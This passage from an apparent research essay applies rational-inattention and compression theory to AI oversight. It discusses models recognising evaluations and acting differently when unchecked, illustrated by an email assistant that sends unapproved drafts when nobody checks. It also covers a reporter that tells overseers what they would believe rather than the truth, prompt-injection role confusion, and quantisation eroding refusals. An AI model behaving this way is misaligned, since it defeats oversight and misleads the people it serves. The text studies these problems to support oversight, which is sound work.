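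This result complicates the obvious remedy for a neglected distinction, which is to raise the penalty for missing it. Gans offers a theoretical explanation. Under certain conditions, training with unequal penalties makes the network's predictions less informative, and no later step can recover what the network failed to learn. The conclusion is sensitive to these conditions, and multiplying all the penalties by a constant can overturn it.

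Gans instead proposes training the network to estimate probabilities accurately and applying the penalties when someone acts on those estimates. If sending an unapproved draft is fifty times as bad as holding an approved one, the assistant should hold any draft with more than a 1 in 51 chance of needing approval. But it can follow that rule only if its estimates still separate drafts above that threshold from those below it.

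## Do people lose distinctions as the theories predict?

Almost any single pattern of errors fits these theories. Suppose someone takes option i in state x with probability P(i|x), and with probability P(i) on average over all states. An observer can always credit that person with the utility

U(i,x) = λ ln [P(i|x)/P(i)]

If the utilities are chosen to fit the observed choices, the choice rule of rational inattention reproduces those choices exactly. A clerk who sends nearly every unapproved draft then counts as a perfect optimiser who doesn't mind sending them. To refute the theory, an experimenter has to fix the utilities beforehand, for instance by paying for correct answers, and then look for choices that no information cost could explain.

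### Two conditions on choices

Caplin and Dean's *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* sets out the two conditions that researchers have since used to test image classifiers and language-model agents. The conditions apply whatever form the information cost takes.

Under the first condition, "no improving action switches", a person can't gain by always replacing one action with another. Suppose a clerk is meant to hold drafts that need approval and send the rest, and earns a point for each correct decision. Half the drafts need approval. The clerk holds 30% of those and 40% of the others, so 57% of the held drafts don't need approval. Sending every held draft instead would earn more points and require no extra information, so no information cost can explain the mistake.

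The second condition, "no improving attention cycles", requires that swapping ways of checking between tasks can't raise the total expected payoff. Suppose the clerk is right 80% of the time when a correct decision earns 1 point, but only 70% of the time when it earns 10. The expected payoffs add up to 0.8 + 7 = 7.8. Swapping the two ways of checking would raise the total to 0.7 + 8 = 8.7 without changing the total information cost, because the clerk would still use each one once. The original arrangement therefore can't have been optimal. A clerk who is right 70% of the time at low stakes and 80% at high stakes meets the condition, and those choices put bounds on the cost. The extra accuracy must cost at least 0.1 points, or the clerk would have wanted it at low stakes too, and at most 1 point, or it wouldn't have been worthwhile at high stakes.

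Caplin and Dean prove that any choices meeting both conditions fit some information cost. They treat ways of learning as goods to allocate among tasks. If no reallocation raises the total payoff, there are prices at which each task keeps the way of learning it already has, and those prices can serve as the information cost. The conditions are lenient enough to allow a fixed capacity, for example, since the cost can be infinite above some limit. Assuming a cost proportional to mutual information gives much sharper predictions.

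### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested both the general theory and the mutual-information cost. They showed students 100 red and blue balls on a screen and paid them according to their answer and the number of red balls. The students knew the odds of each number in advance and faced each task 50 or 75 times. They had no time limit and couldn't leave early by finishing quickly, so anyone could have counted the balls, but very few did. Their mistakes therefore came mainly from unwillingness to make the effort to count.

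Dean and Neligh tested Matějka and McKay's result that adding an option can lead people to choose one they had ignored. They showed 28 people a screen with 49 or 51 red balls. A safe option always paid 50 points, each worth a 1% chance of a prize, and a second option paid slightly more than 50 points if there were 51 red balls but less if there were 49. When there were 51, participants took the second option 28% of the time. This rose to 56% when Dean and Neligh added a third option, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51, presumably because the number of red balls had become worth finding out. If people's attention were fixed, a new option could not make them choose an old one more often.

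In another experiment, 52 people judged whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, and a correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. Among them, 81% showed no significant violation of either of Caplin and Dean's conditions. The mutual-information cost fit less well. With two equally likely states, it implies that the odds of a correct answer are e^(u/λ), where u is the reward and λ is the price of information. The table compares the results with this prediction at the constant λ that fits them best, about 72 points per nat.

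| Points for a correct answer | Correct answers | Predicted at a constant price | Price that would fit this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 52% | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 64% | 45 |
| 70 | 73% | 73% | 72 |
| 95 | 75% | 79% | 86 |

With a fixed capacity, accuracy would have been the same in every row. People did respond to the stakes, but much more weakly than a constant price of information implies. Averages can exaggerate how weak the response is, because mixing people with different information prices also flattens it. However, Dean and Neligh found the same pattern within individuals. In 221 comparisons between two levels of stakes, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than a constant price implies 66 times and significantly faster 8 times.

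In a third experiment, 54 people earned $10 for correctly judging whether a screen showed 47 or 53 red balls, and the probability of each number varied. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time when both numbers are equally likely. If the probability of 47 rises to 75%, then under the mutual-information cost this person should still be 80% sure of whichever answer they give. This requires answering "47" on 92% of all screens and recognising only 27% of the screens with 53. Once the probability of 47 passes 80%, they should stop looking and always answer "47".

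Participants followed this prediction only in part. About 30% of those who should have stopped looking did so, but so did up to 13% of those who should have continued. Even when 47 had a probability of 85%, participants recognised 49% of the screens with 53. They also misjudged 9% of the screens with 47, so they were right about 85% of the time overall, no better than if they had always answered "47". On average, people continued to distinguish the rare case for longer than the theory predicts. This may be partly because the screens varied in difficulty, and a person may look more closely at an unusually easy one.

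### When two situations look alike

The main objection to mutual information as a measure of attention is that it depends only on probabilities, not on how similar two states are. If two numbers are equally likely, telling them apart with 90% accuracy takes 0.53 bits, whether they are 50 and 51 or 10 and 90.

Dean and Neligh tested this with 23 people, who earned $10 for correctly saying whether the number of red balls was in the lower or upper half of a range centred near 50. The reward was the same for every number in a given half, so under the mutual-information cost people should be as accurate with 51 red balls as with 60. Accuracy instead rose by about 3 percentage points with each ball further from 50.

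Rate-distortion theory can often explain such confusions through the distortion measure. *Rate-distortion theory and human perception* (Sims, 2016) applies the theory to visual working memory and to absolute identification, in which a person names which of several known stimuli, such as lines of different lengths, has just appeared. (Sims here is the psychologist Chris R. Sims, not the economist who began rational inattention.) In a 1956 review, George Miller estimated people's capacity for such judgements at about 2.6 bits, enough to identify six or seven stimuli without error. If the distortion measure treats mistaking a line for one of similar length as a small error, the best code at that capacity will mostly make errors of that kind.

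This explanation doesn't work for the red balls, because participants forfeited the same $10 for placing 51 in the lower half as for placing 60 there. Unless they minded obvious mistakes more than the payments implied, similarity must have affected how much effort it took to get the information.

However, the effect depends on the task. In an earlier version of *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2017) also asked 24 people to find the most common letter in a grid and say whether it came before or after N in the alphabet. Accuracy was unrelated to the letter's distance from N. Neighbours in the alphabet don't look especially alike, so the mutual-information cost was a reasonable approximation for this task.

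### Rival costs

Economists have proposed several other information costs, each of which changes the order in which an agent loses distinctions. Hébert and Woodford divide the states into overlapping groups called neighbourhoods. Their cost is

Σ μ(Xₙ) κₙ Iₙ

where μ(Xₙ) is the probability that the state lies in neighbourhood n, κₙ is the price of information within it, and Iₙ is the information the agent gains about which of its states is the true one. Dean and Neligh used one neighbourhood containing every number and a smaller one for each pair of adjacent numbers. Distinguishing two adjacent numbers then incurs both prices. With their estimates and a $10 reward, someone choosing between only two possible numbers would be right 86% of the time if the numbers were far apart, but 72% if they were adjacent. An agent with this cost loses distinctions between similar states first, even when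 confusing them is just as harmful as confusing dissimilar ones.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz start from the idea that two independent tests should together cost the sum of what they cost separately. Mutual information doesn't have this property, because a second test usually finds less uncertainty left to remove. With some further assumptions, they derive the log-likelihood ratio cost

Σ βᵢⱼ D(signals in state i ‖ signals in state j)

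Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum runs over all ordered pairs of states, and βᵢⱼ measures how hard it is to tell i from j. For numerical states, they set βᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(i − j)². A signal that separates 10 from 90 then costs 1/6,400 as much as an equally reliable one that separates 50 from 51.

This cost also stays the same however rare a state is, so the agent gives up rare distinctions much sooner than it does under mutual information. In the earlier example of an agent that can ask before acting, the agent under mutual information starts to ask once the loss from a forbidden action exceeds 4.15 if one case in a hundred is forbidden, and 13.4 if one in a million is. With the log-likelihood ratio cost and each β set to 1, the thresholds are about 79 and 800,000, close to the earlier figures for an agent that has to use a full bit on every case.

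Caplin, Dean and Leahy still penalise information by the amount of uncertainty it removes, but allow measures of uncertainty other than Shannon's entropy. Dean and Neligh tried a family of generalised entropies with one extra parameter. Fitted to the stakes experiment, it gives accuracies of 67%, 72%, 73% and 74%, close to the observed figures. The fitted penalty is small for weak evidence about two equally likely states but very large for certainty. An agent would therefore become less reliable at telling the states apart well before it stopped distinguishing them altogether.

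This fit is hard to believe beyond the range of the experiment. It implies that someone would need a reward of about $6 million to reach 90% accuracy, although some participants were nearly always right even for 5 points. The fit averages over very different people. It would also make learning about a state with a 1% probability prohibitively difficult, which the experiment didn't test. And it still treats all states with the same payoffs alike, regardless of how similar they are to each other.

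The model that best fitted Dean and Neligh's two experiments on stakes and similarity used both generalised entropy and neighbourhoods. It scored 624 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, while mutual information scored 1,681 (lower is better). They did not include the log-likelihood ratio cost in the comparison. In the published version of *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) also conclude that a good model needs a more flexible response to incentives and has to make some states harder to tell apart than others.

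### Habits, effort and time

In the red-ball task, participants could see everything they needed on the screen. Psychologists have also studied what people lose when they have to remember which action suits which situation. They call the mutual information between situations and actions "policy complexity", and reducing it "policy compression". The choice rule predicts that an agent that compresses its policy will lean towards the actions it takes most often.

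Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, found this bias across a set of tasks. It was stronger when several situations shared the same best action and when people had more to remember. People with a lot to remember therefore tend to fall back on habitual actions and lose the distinctions that call for unusual ones. Lai and Gershman report that models without policy compression couldn't explain their results. The evidence is less decisive for an older experiment in which people learned more slowly as the number of images increased. The model in *A rate-distortion theory analysis of human bounded rational learning* fitted those data about as well as the original explanation, that working memory decays.

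People may also simplify their behaviour because thinking takes time. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, ran four experiments to separate the effect of time from that of mental effort. Participants saw one image at a time and pressed a key, and each image had its own best key. In the first three experiments, the best key earned a reward 75% of the time and any other key 25%. Each block lasted about three minutes, so slower answers left time for fewer rewards.

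| Participants analysed | What varied | When policy complexity was higher |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | Pause between trials: 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds | Longer pauses |
| 99 | Number of images: 2, 4 or 6 | More images |
| 153 | Number of images: 2, 6 or 7 | More images |
| 119 | Larger reward: 0.025 or 2.5 cents | Higher reward |

A time cost predicts the first result, because extra thought makes a smaller difference to the number of trials a person can fit in when the pauses are long. But even after Liu and colleagues accounted for time, participants' actions generally depended less on the image than they should have. In the fourth experiment, every trial lasted 1.5 seconds, so quick answers saved no time, but people still used less information than they needed to earn the most.

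Liu and colleagues compared three models of the penalty for mental effort: none, one proportional to policy complexity, and one with an added quadratic term, which makes each further bit add more to the penalty than the last. The quadratic model predicted the data best in all four experiments. However, they chose these models after collecting the data, and they needed a special assumption for the fourth experiment. In its low-reward condition, the best possible performance earned less than a cent more than the worst, so a rational agent wouldn't have looked at the images. Participants did look, and Liu and colleagues accounted for this by assuming that a correct answer felt worth 75% as much as in the high-reward condition.

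The stakes experiment with the red balls also suggests that the price per bit rises as people use more information. When Dean and Neligh modeled the cost as a power of mutual information, the best-fitting power was 4.2, so people seem to fall between a constant price per bit and a fixed capacity. If the price rises with the total information a person uses, a harder task will leave less attention for everything else, as a volatile market does for a firm with a fixed capacity.

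Even if people weigh effort against reward, they may misjudge the effort. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) asked people how much they would pay to make a task easier. People offered more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had understood their own attention costs. Learning and feedback didn't necessarily remove the bias. How well people allocate attention may also depend on skill. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the value of saving that time for later moves. Strong players balanced the two, while weaker players spent too long on their moves. Having less time also led players away from the optimum.

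### From people to machines

Caplin and Dean's conditions are in one respect easier to test on machines than on people, because an experimenter can restart an AI agent from the same state thousands of times, without the practice or fatigue that can change a person's performance.

The utilities are harder to establish. Dean and Neligh could reward people with chances of winning a prize, but an AI agent pursues whatever objective its training produced. If the agent violates one of the conditions, the reason may be that the experimenter assumed the wrong utilities.

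There is little reason to expect the human cost curve to apply to language models. It reflects effort and memory, and people can try harder when the stakes rise. A model's weights and context window don't grow with the reward, although it can sometimes use more computation on a harder problem.

Similarity probably matters for machines as well, but a model may not represent the same things as similar that a person would. "Approved by the lawyer" and "awaiting approval by the lawyer" share most of their words. If a network represents them by nearly identical vectors, they will be as hard for it to tell apart as 50 and 51 red balls are for a person, even if confusing them carries a large penalty. If the vectors are very different, the phrases will be easier to tell apart, more like two letters of the alphabet. Researchers would have to measure this for each model, since experiments on people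 can't show which phrases a model represents as similar.

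## Which distinctions does oversight rely on?

People who oversee an AI agent need its behaviour to reflect at least six distinctions. The email assistant offers an example of each. (The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for.)

- Permitted or forbidden: the assistant may offer free delivery but not a discount.
- Approved or awaiting approval: the lawyer has cleared Monday's draft but hasn't yet replied about Tuesday's.
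- An instruction from the principal or text found in data: the manager asks the assistant to forward a contract, or a line in a client's attachment does.
- Checked or assumed: the assistant has looked up the client's credit limit, or has reused last year's figure.
- Reversible or irreversible: the assistant can delete a saved draft but can't recall a sent one.
- True or merely what the overseer would believe: the assistant reports that the client accepted the terms, and the manager would believe this whether or not it happened.

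Developers already try to train some of these distinctions into their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by who issued them and gives no authority to tool outputs or quoted text. It also calls for extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 revision, which puts more weight on judgement in situations that instructions don't cover, while still requiring faithfulness to human intent and oversight. Models don't reliably make these distinctions, though. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model tends to judge who is speaking by how the text sounds, regardless of its label.

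It is easy to lose track of whether a conclusion was checked or assumed, because it looks the same either way. Walsh (2026), in *Support Sufficiency as Consequence-Sensitive Compression in Belief Arbitration*, argues that a system can keep the right conclusion, drop the evidence behind it, and then fail to verify or hold back when it should. But in Walsh's simulation, the system that always kept fine detail earned less overall than systems that varied the detail with the stakes, even though it chose the right hypothesis most often. The extra detail used resources and split the system's experience into categories too narrow to learn from.

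### Truth and what an overseer would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the last distinction on the list with an AI that guards a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People prefer plans whose predicted footage looks good. But the footage looks equally good whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show a picture of it.

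The predictor must represent the hacking, or it couldn't predict what the hacked camera will show. So developers could add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training doesn't distinguish. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and reports its content. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. If people label every training case correctly, the two give the same answers in training and have the same loss. They differ only when the footage would fool a person. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator has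 the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

In the information bottleneck, the relevance variable here is the answer a person would give. A safe diamond and a convincingly faked one lead to the same answer, so the best code merges them. It merged approved and unapproved discounts for the same reason when the relevance variable was whether the client signs.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that for a large enough predictor, a penalty on the reporter's complexity could favour the human simulator over the direct translator. The direct translator has to map the predictor's concepts onto human ones, and this mapping can grow with the predictor. A capacity limit might still favour honesty because the human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, but the size of that model is fixed.

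The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, considers compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state is meant to keep enough information to answer questions but too little to work out what a person would believe. In the counterexample, the best compression simulates the person's beliefs and encodes only those. It beats any code that would support honest translation because it can discard everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a person. The Center doesn't know whether such a compression is computationally feasible, and expects that in practice the best compressor would mix the two approaches.

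### Differences the agent should not act on

Oversight also requires that some differences not affect behaviour, above all whether anyone is checking. An overseer wants the assistant's actions to carry information about whether the lawyer has approved a draft but, for any given draft, to have zero mutual information with whether someone is checking. Otherwise, tests don't show how the assistant behaves when no one is checking.

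Current models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. The task was somewhat artificial, because the ratings were also affected by the writing style of whichever model had produced a real transcript. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal states of six models and found that they separated test prompts from real ones in all six.

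It is less clear whether models act on this recognition. Li and colleagues measured only what models can do when asked. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats any effect on safety-relevant behaviour as a separate question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and could make it behave as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activations. But in 2026, Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. Even the possibility that a model acts on this recognition can make a test hard to interpret, and one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise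 the evaluation.

If an agent does act on the difference, a capacity limit can help oversight. Suppose the email assistant's objective gives it 1 point for sending an unapproved draft when nobody is checking, −4 points for sending one when somebody is, and 0 for holding the draft. Someone checks half of these drafts, and the assistant has to use information to find out which. The choice rule of rational inattention gives the following results.

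| Information price λ | Sends when nobody is checking | Sends when somebody is checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.02% |

When λ is above about 1.5, the assistant holds every draft, because it isn't worth finding out whether anyone is checking. When λ falls from 1 to 0.5, the assistant looks better in checks but behaves worse outside them.

The assistant can still behave badly after losing this difference. If someone checks only one draft in ten, the assistant sends every draft once λ exceeds about 3.3, though the checks would then at least reveal the problem.

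Reducing an agent's overall capacity is a poor way to stop it from distinguishing tests from real use, since this may also remove distinctions that oversight needs. It might not even work, because a smaller model might still recognise a test from an obvious layout. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models recognise tests more by context and less by format. Developers can instead make tests resemble real use. An agent of any capacity will be unable to tell the two apart if they look exactly alike to it.

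### Which distinctions are most at risk?

The theories suggest four questions about each distinction that oversight needs.

1. Does the trained loss depend on it?
2. How much is at stake, and how often? Rarity mattered much less in the ask-first example than for an agent that plans ahead.
3. Does the default already make the distinction? A default policy can include a general rule against revealing passwords, but not the fact that the lawyer has cleared Monday's draft.
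4. Can the agent recover it from elsewhere? Something also has to prompt the agent to look. If the notes describe a draft as "ready", the assistant has no reason to search for the lawyer's reply. The overseer may not notice the loss either. OpenAI says that when a ChatGPT conversation is too long for the model to process in full, the user may not know which parts it can still see.

The table ranks the distinctions from most to least likely to be lost by an agent trained mainly to complete tasks. It splits "permitted or forbidden" into general norms and rules for a single task, because the two differ greatly in how likely they are to be lost.

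| Distinction | Trained loss depends on it? | Stakes and frequency | In the default? | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or merely what the overseer would believe | No, where the two differ | High, rare | Unclear | Only with evidence the overseer lacks |
| Permitted or forbidden by a rule for this task | Seldom | Varied, often rare | No | Only from the original conversation or its author |
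| Approved or awaiting approval | Seldom | Often high, frequent | Only as a habit of asking | Yes, from records or by asking |
| Checked or assumed | When a wrong assumption spoils the result | Usually low, frequent | Only as a habit of checking | Yes, by checking again |
| Instruction from the principal or text found in data | If training covers it | High, rare | Partly | While messages keep their labels |
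| Permitted or forbidden by a general norm | Usually | High, rare | Yes | Seldom needs recovering |
| Reversible or irreversible | Often, since lasting mistakes also harm the task | High, frequent | Largely | Usually, from a tool's description |

The ranking is a judgement, because the theories provide no common scale for the four questions. The first question gets the most weight because extra capacity can't make up for an objective that ignores a distinction. The order also depends on the agent's surroundings. An assistant that can't reach the lawyer's records is more likely to lose track of approvals, and one whose notes combine messages from several people may lose track of who gave which instruction.

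### Objectives that leave something out

Even an agent with unlimited capacity can do harm if its objective omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people care about and limited resources to spend on them. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes. If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective rewards.

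One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose no score can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16. If its objective rewards only revenue and engagement, it can first raise the total to 20 by bringing all four scores to 5. But it then keeps going until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

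Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result. Under certain conditions, pursuing any fixed incomplete objective eventually reduces people's utility below any given level. The conditions require that moving far enough from the present state in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The lawyer's chance to object could be such an attribute. Waiting for the lawyer takes time that the assistant could spend closing deals. An assistant with little capacity may lose track of which drafts need approval, while one with ample capacity may know which ones do and send them anyway to avoid the wait.

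Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One requires the agent to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, but the agent must then track them, which takes capacity for distinctions its objective doesn't reward. The other lets people revise the objective at regular intervals. This works in their model if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The agent must also not obstruct the revisions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions in which an agent's objective can be catastrophic even if the agent cares about all the same attributes as people.

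A reasonable counter-argument is that doing a task well often requires the same distinctions as overseeing it. The diamond vault's predictor has to represent hacking to predict the footage. An assistant may need to track approvals if clients cancel after learning that a discount was never valid.

This argument is strongest when breaking a rule harms the results that the agent's training measures. It is weaker if the harm comes later or falls on someone else. Even when the results suffer, the agent may group forbidden actions with permitted ones. In the earlier example, clients signed 90% of discount offers, with or without approval, and 60% of offers at the list price. Suppose cancellations reduce the signing rate for unapproved discounts to 60%. The information bottleneck can now separate them from approved discounts, but it merges them with list-price offers, which the assistant is allowed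 to send.

### Five predictions

Researchers can test the theories' predictions on compressed networks and on agents that summarise their own history. Some of these predictions follow strictly for an ideal agent, while others need further assumptions.

A larger budget never increases total loss, because an agent with more room can always reproduce what it did with less. But it can still lose a particular distinction that a smaller budget kept. Suppose an assistant scores drafts from 1 to 6 for legal risk, with each score equally likely, and has to sort them into groups that minimise squared error. With two groups, the best division is 1–3 and 4–6. With three, it is 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. If drafts scoring 4 or more need approval, moving from two groups to three loses that boundary, because 3 and 4 now share a group. An experiment should therefore test several budgets and many rules.

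Raising the price of a missed rule reduces misses. Let M be the frequency of misses, w their price and A everything else the agent tries to minimise, including its information penalty. The agent minimises A + wM. Suppose behaviour 1 is best at price w₁ and behaviour 2 is best at a higher price w₂. Then

A₁ + w₁M₁ ≤ A₂ + w₁M₂ and A₂ + w₂M₂ ≤ A₁ + w₂M₁

Adding these gives (w₂ − w₁)(M₂ − M₁) ≤ 0, so misses can't become more frequent when w increases. But the agent could reduce misses by holding every draft, without regaining the distinction, so an experiment also has to count needless holds. The prediction also assumes that training finds the best behaviour at each value of w, and the pneumonia networks of Caplin and colleagues give some reason to doubt this.

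Losses can accumulate when an agent repeatedly compresses its own summaries. If the agent has no outside source, the data-processing inequality implies that no summary can contain more information about the original than the one before it. The inequality alone does not imply a steady decline, which requires a further assumption. If each round independently preserves a rule 90% of the time, the rule survives ten rounds only 35% of the time. But if later summaries copy earlier ones word for word, nearly all the loss may occur in the first round.

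Norms that are already part of an agent's default policy survive compression. This is strictly true if the default is fixed and following the norm earns the same reward as breaking it. It can fail if breaking the norm earns more reward or if the agent can optimise its default. To test this, researchers could give an agent two rules of similar length and importance, only one of which its training already covers, and see which it still follows after compression.

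Compression should lose rules about how to work before it loses descriptions of the product. This prediction relies most on an added assumption, because nothing in the mathematics distinguishes a procedure from a product. The assumption is that whatever shaped the compression rewarded a good result more than the right way of reaching it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some early support, finding that summaries kept rules about process least often. A stricter test would change only what the compressor's training rewards. If rewarding the compressor for following procedures didn't make it retain those rules better, the explanation would probably be wrong.

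## What do neural networks lose when they are compressed?

Developers compress trained networks so that they take up less memory and run faster. Pruning deletes some of the weights or whole units. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. Distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce a larger one's outputs. Key-value cache eviction leaves the weights unchanged and reduces the model's working memory. At every layer, a language model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token it has processed, and eviction deletes some of these pairs.

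The weights hold the agent's default policy, including the general norms it learned in training. Pruning, quantisation and distillation can damage those norms. Eviction is mainly a risk to rules that exist only in the prompt, such as the lawyer's request in the email assistant's conversation.

### Which features a small network keeps

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show what happens when there are more features than dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a message mentions a price. In their model, each feature is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses n features x into m numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs them as

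x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. This is a weighted squared error like the one in rate-distortion theory, but the limit is on dimensions instead of bits.

With 20 features, 5 dimensions and no ReLU, the network represented each of the five most important features in its own dimension and output the average value for the rest. Reverse water-filling ranks components by variance times weight. All the features here have the same variance, so it would also rank them by importance. But water-filling divides bits so that every component it keeps has the same weighted error, whereas this network kept each feature completely or not at all.

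Adding the ReLU lets the network store several features in overlapping directions when features are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. In their example with five features and two dimensions, the network kept two features when all five were always active, four when each was absent 80% of the time, and all five when each was absent 90% of the time.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose two features compete for one dimension, each active with probability p, and their importances are 1 and I. The network can store h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h then indicates the first feature and a negative h the second, so the network recovers whichever one is active. It fails only when both are, and each reconstruction is then too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Dropping the second feature and always answering with its average loses I(p/3 − p²/4).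 Sharing is better when

p < 2I/(1 + 2.5I)

A feature one-tenth as important as the other is therefore kept if p is below 0.16. If the second feature is rarer than the first, its rarity hardly affects whether it is kept, because rarity reduces the benefit of keeping it and the interference it causes by nearly the same factor. However, this is true of the best arrangement, which training may not find for a feature that seldom appears in the data.

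*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that a network that is too narrow can leave out some features even when all of them are equally important.

### Shared space or coarser concepts?

Superposition became the leading explanation for why a single neuron in a real network often responds to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network that had supplied the best-known examples. Cammarata trained improved versions of that network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated ones, so one neuron for cars in a small network corresponded to several neurons for particular kinds of car in a large one. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job,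 counting positive and negative activations separately. That estimate rests on preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about the author of a Gospel, and both times it makes the model more likely to answer "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

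The dispute continues. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations among a model's expert neurons (those it switches on selectively) and raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. They still found some neurons with several unrelated roles. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models and found that, for each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer, but not in the neurons. Since the toy model also squeezes features through a narrow vector, its results could hold for the residual stream even if Cammarata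 is right about neurons.

The two accounts predict different failures for a small email assistant. Under superposition, it might misread a draft's approval status only when some unrelated feature was also active, so its errors would look haphazard. If small networks use coarser concepts, "approved" and "awaiting approval" could merge into one concept, and the assistant would confuse them everywhere. That would be worse for oversight, and it resembles the merging in the information bottleneck. But Cammarata compared networks trained separately at different sizes. A pruned or quantised network formed its concepts before it was compressed, and it usually gets little or no further training to reorganise them.

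### Pruning and rare examples

Hooker and colleagues studied pruned image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained many networks at each level of pruning, since a single pruned network may differ from the original by chance. They then identified the images for which the most frequent answer among the pruned networks differed from the most frequent answer among the unpruned ones. Pruning barely changed overall accuracy but made the networks less accurate on rare and atypical images.

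A loss like this is easy to miss in an average. If one kind of image makes up 1% of a test set and accuracy on it falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. Disagreement isn't always a loss, though, because the definition doesn't require the unpruned networks' answer to be correct.

### Refusal in quantised language models

Most chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, so refusal is a way to test whether a general norm survives compression of the weights. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in several formats. These included AWQ and GPTQ, 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights, and formats from GGUF, a family widely used for running models locally. The GGUF names begin with Q, followed by the approximate number of bits per weight.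 Kadadekar measured quality by how similar the answers were to reference texts and how coherent they were.

| Format | Models tested | Quality held, but refusal fell by at least 10 points | Largest change in refusal rate, as judged by a model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
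| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

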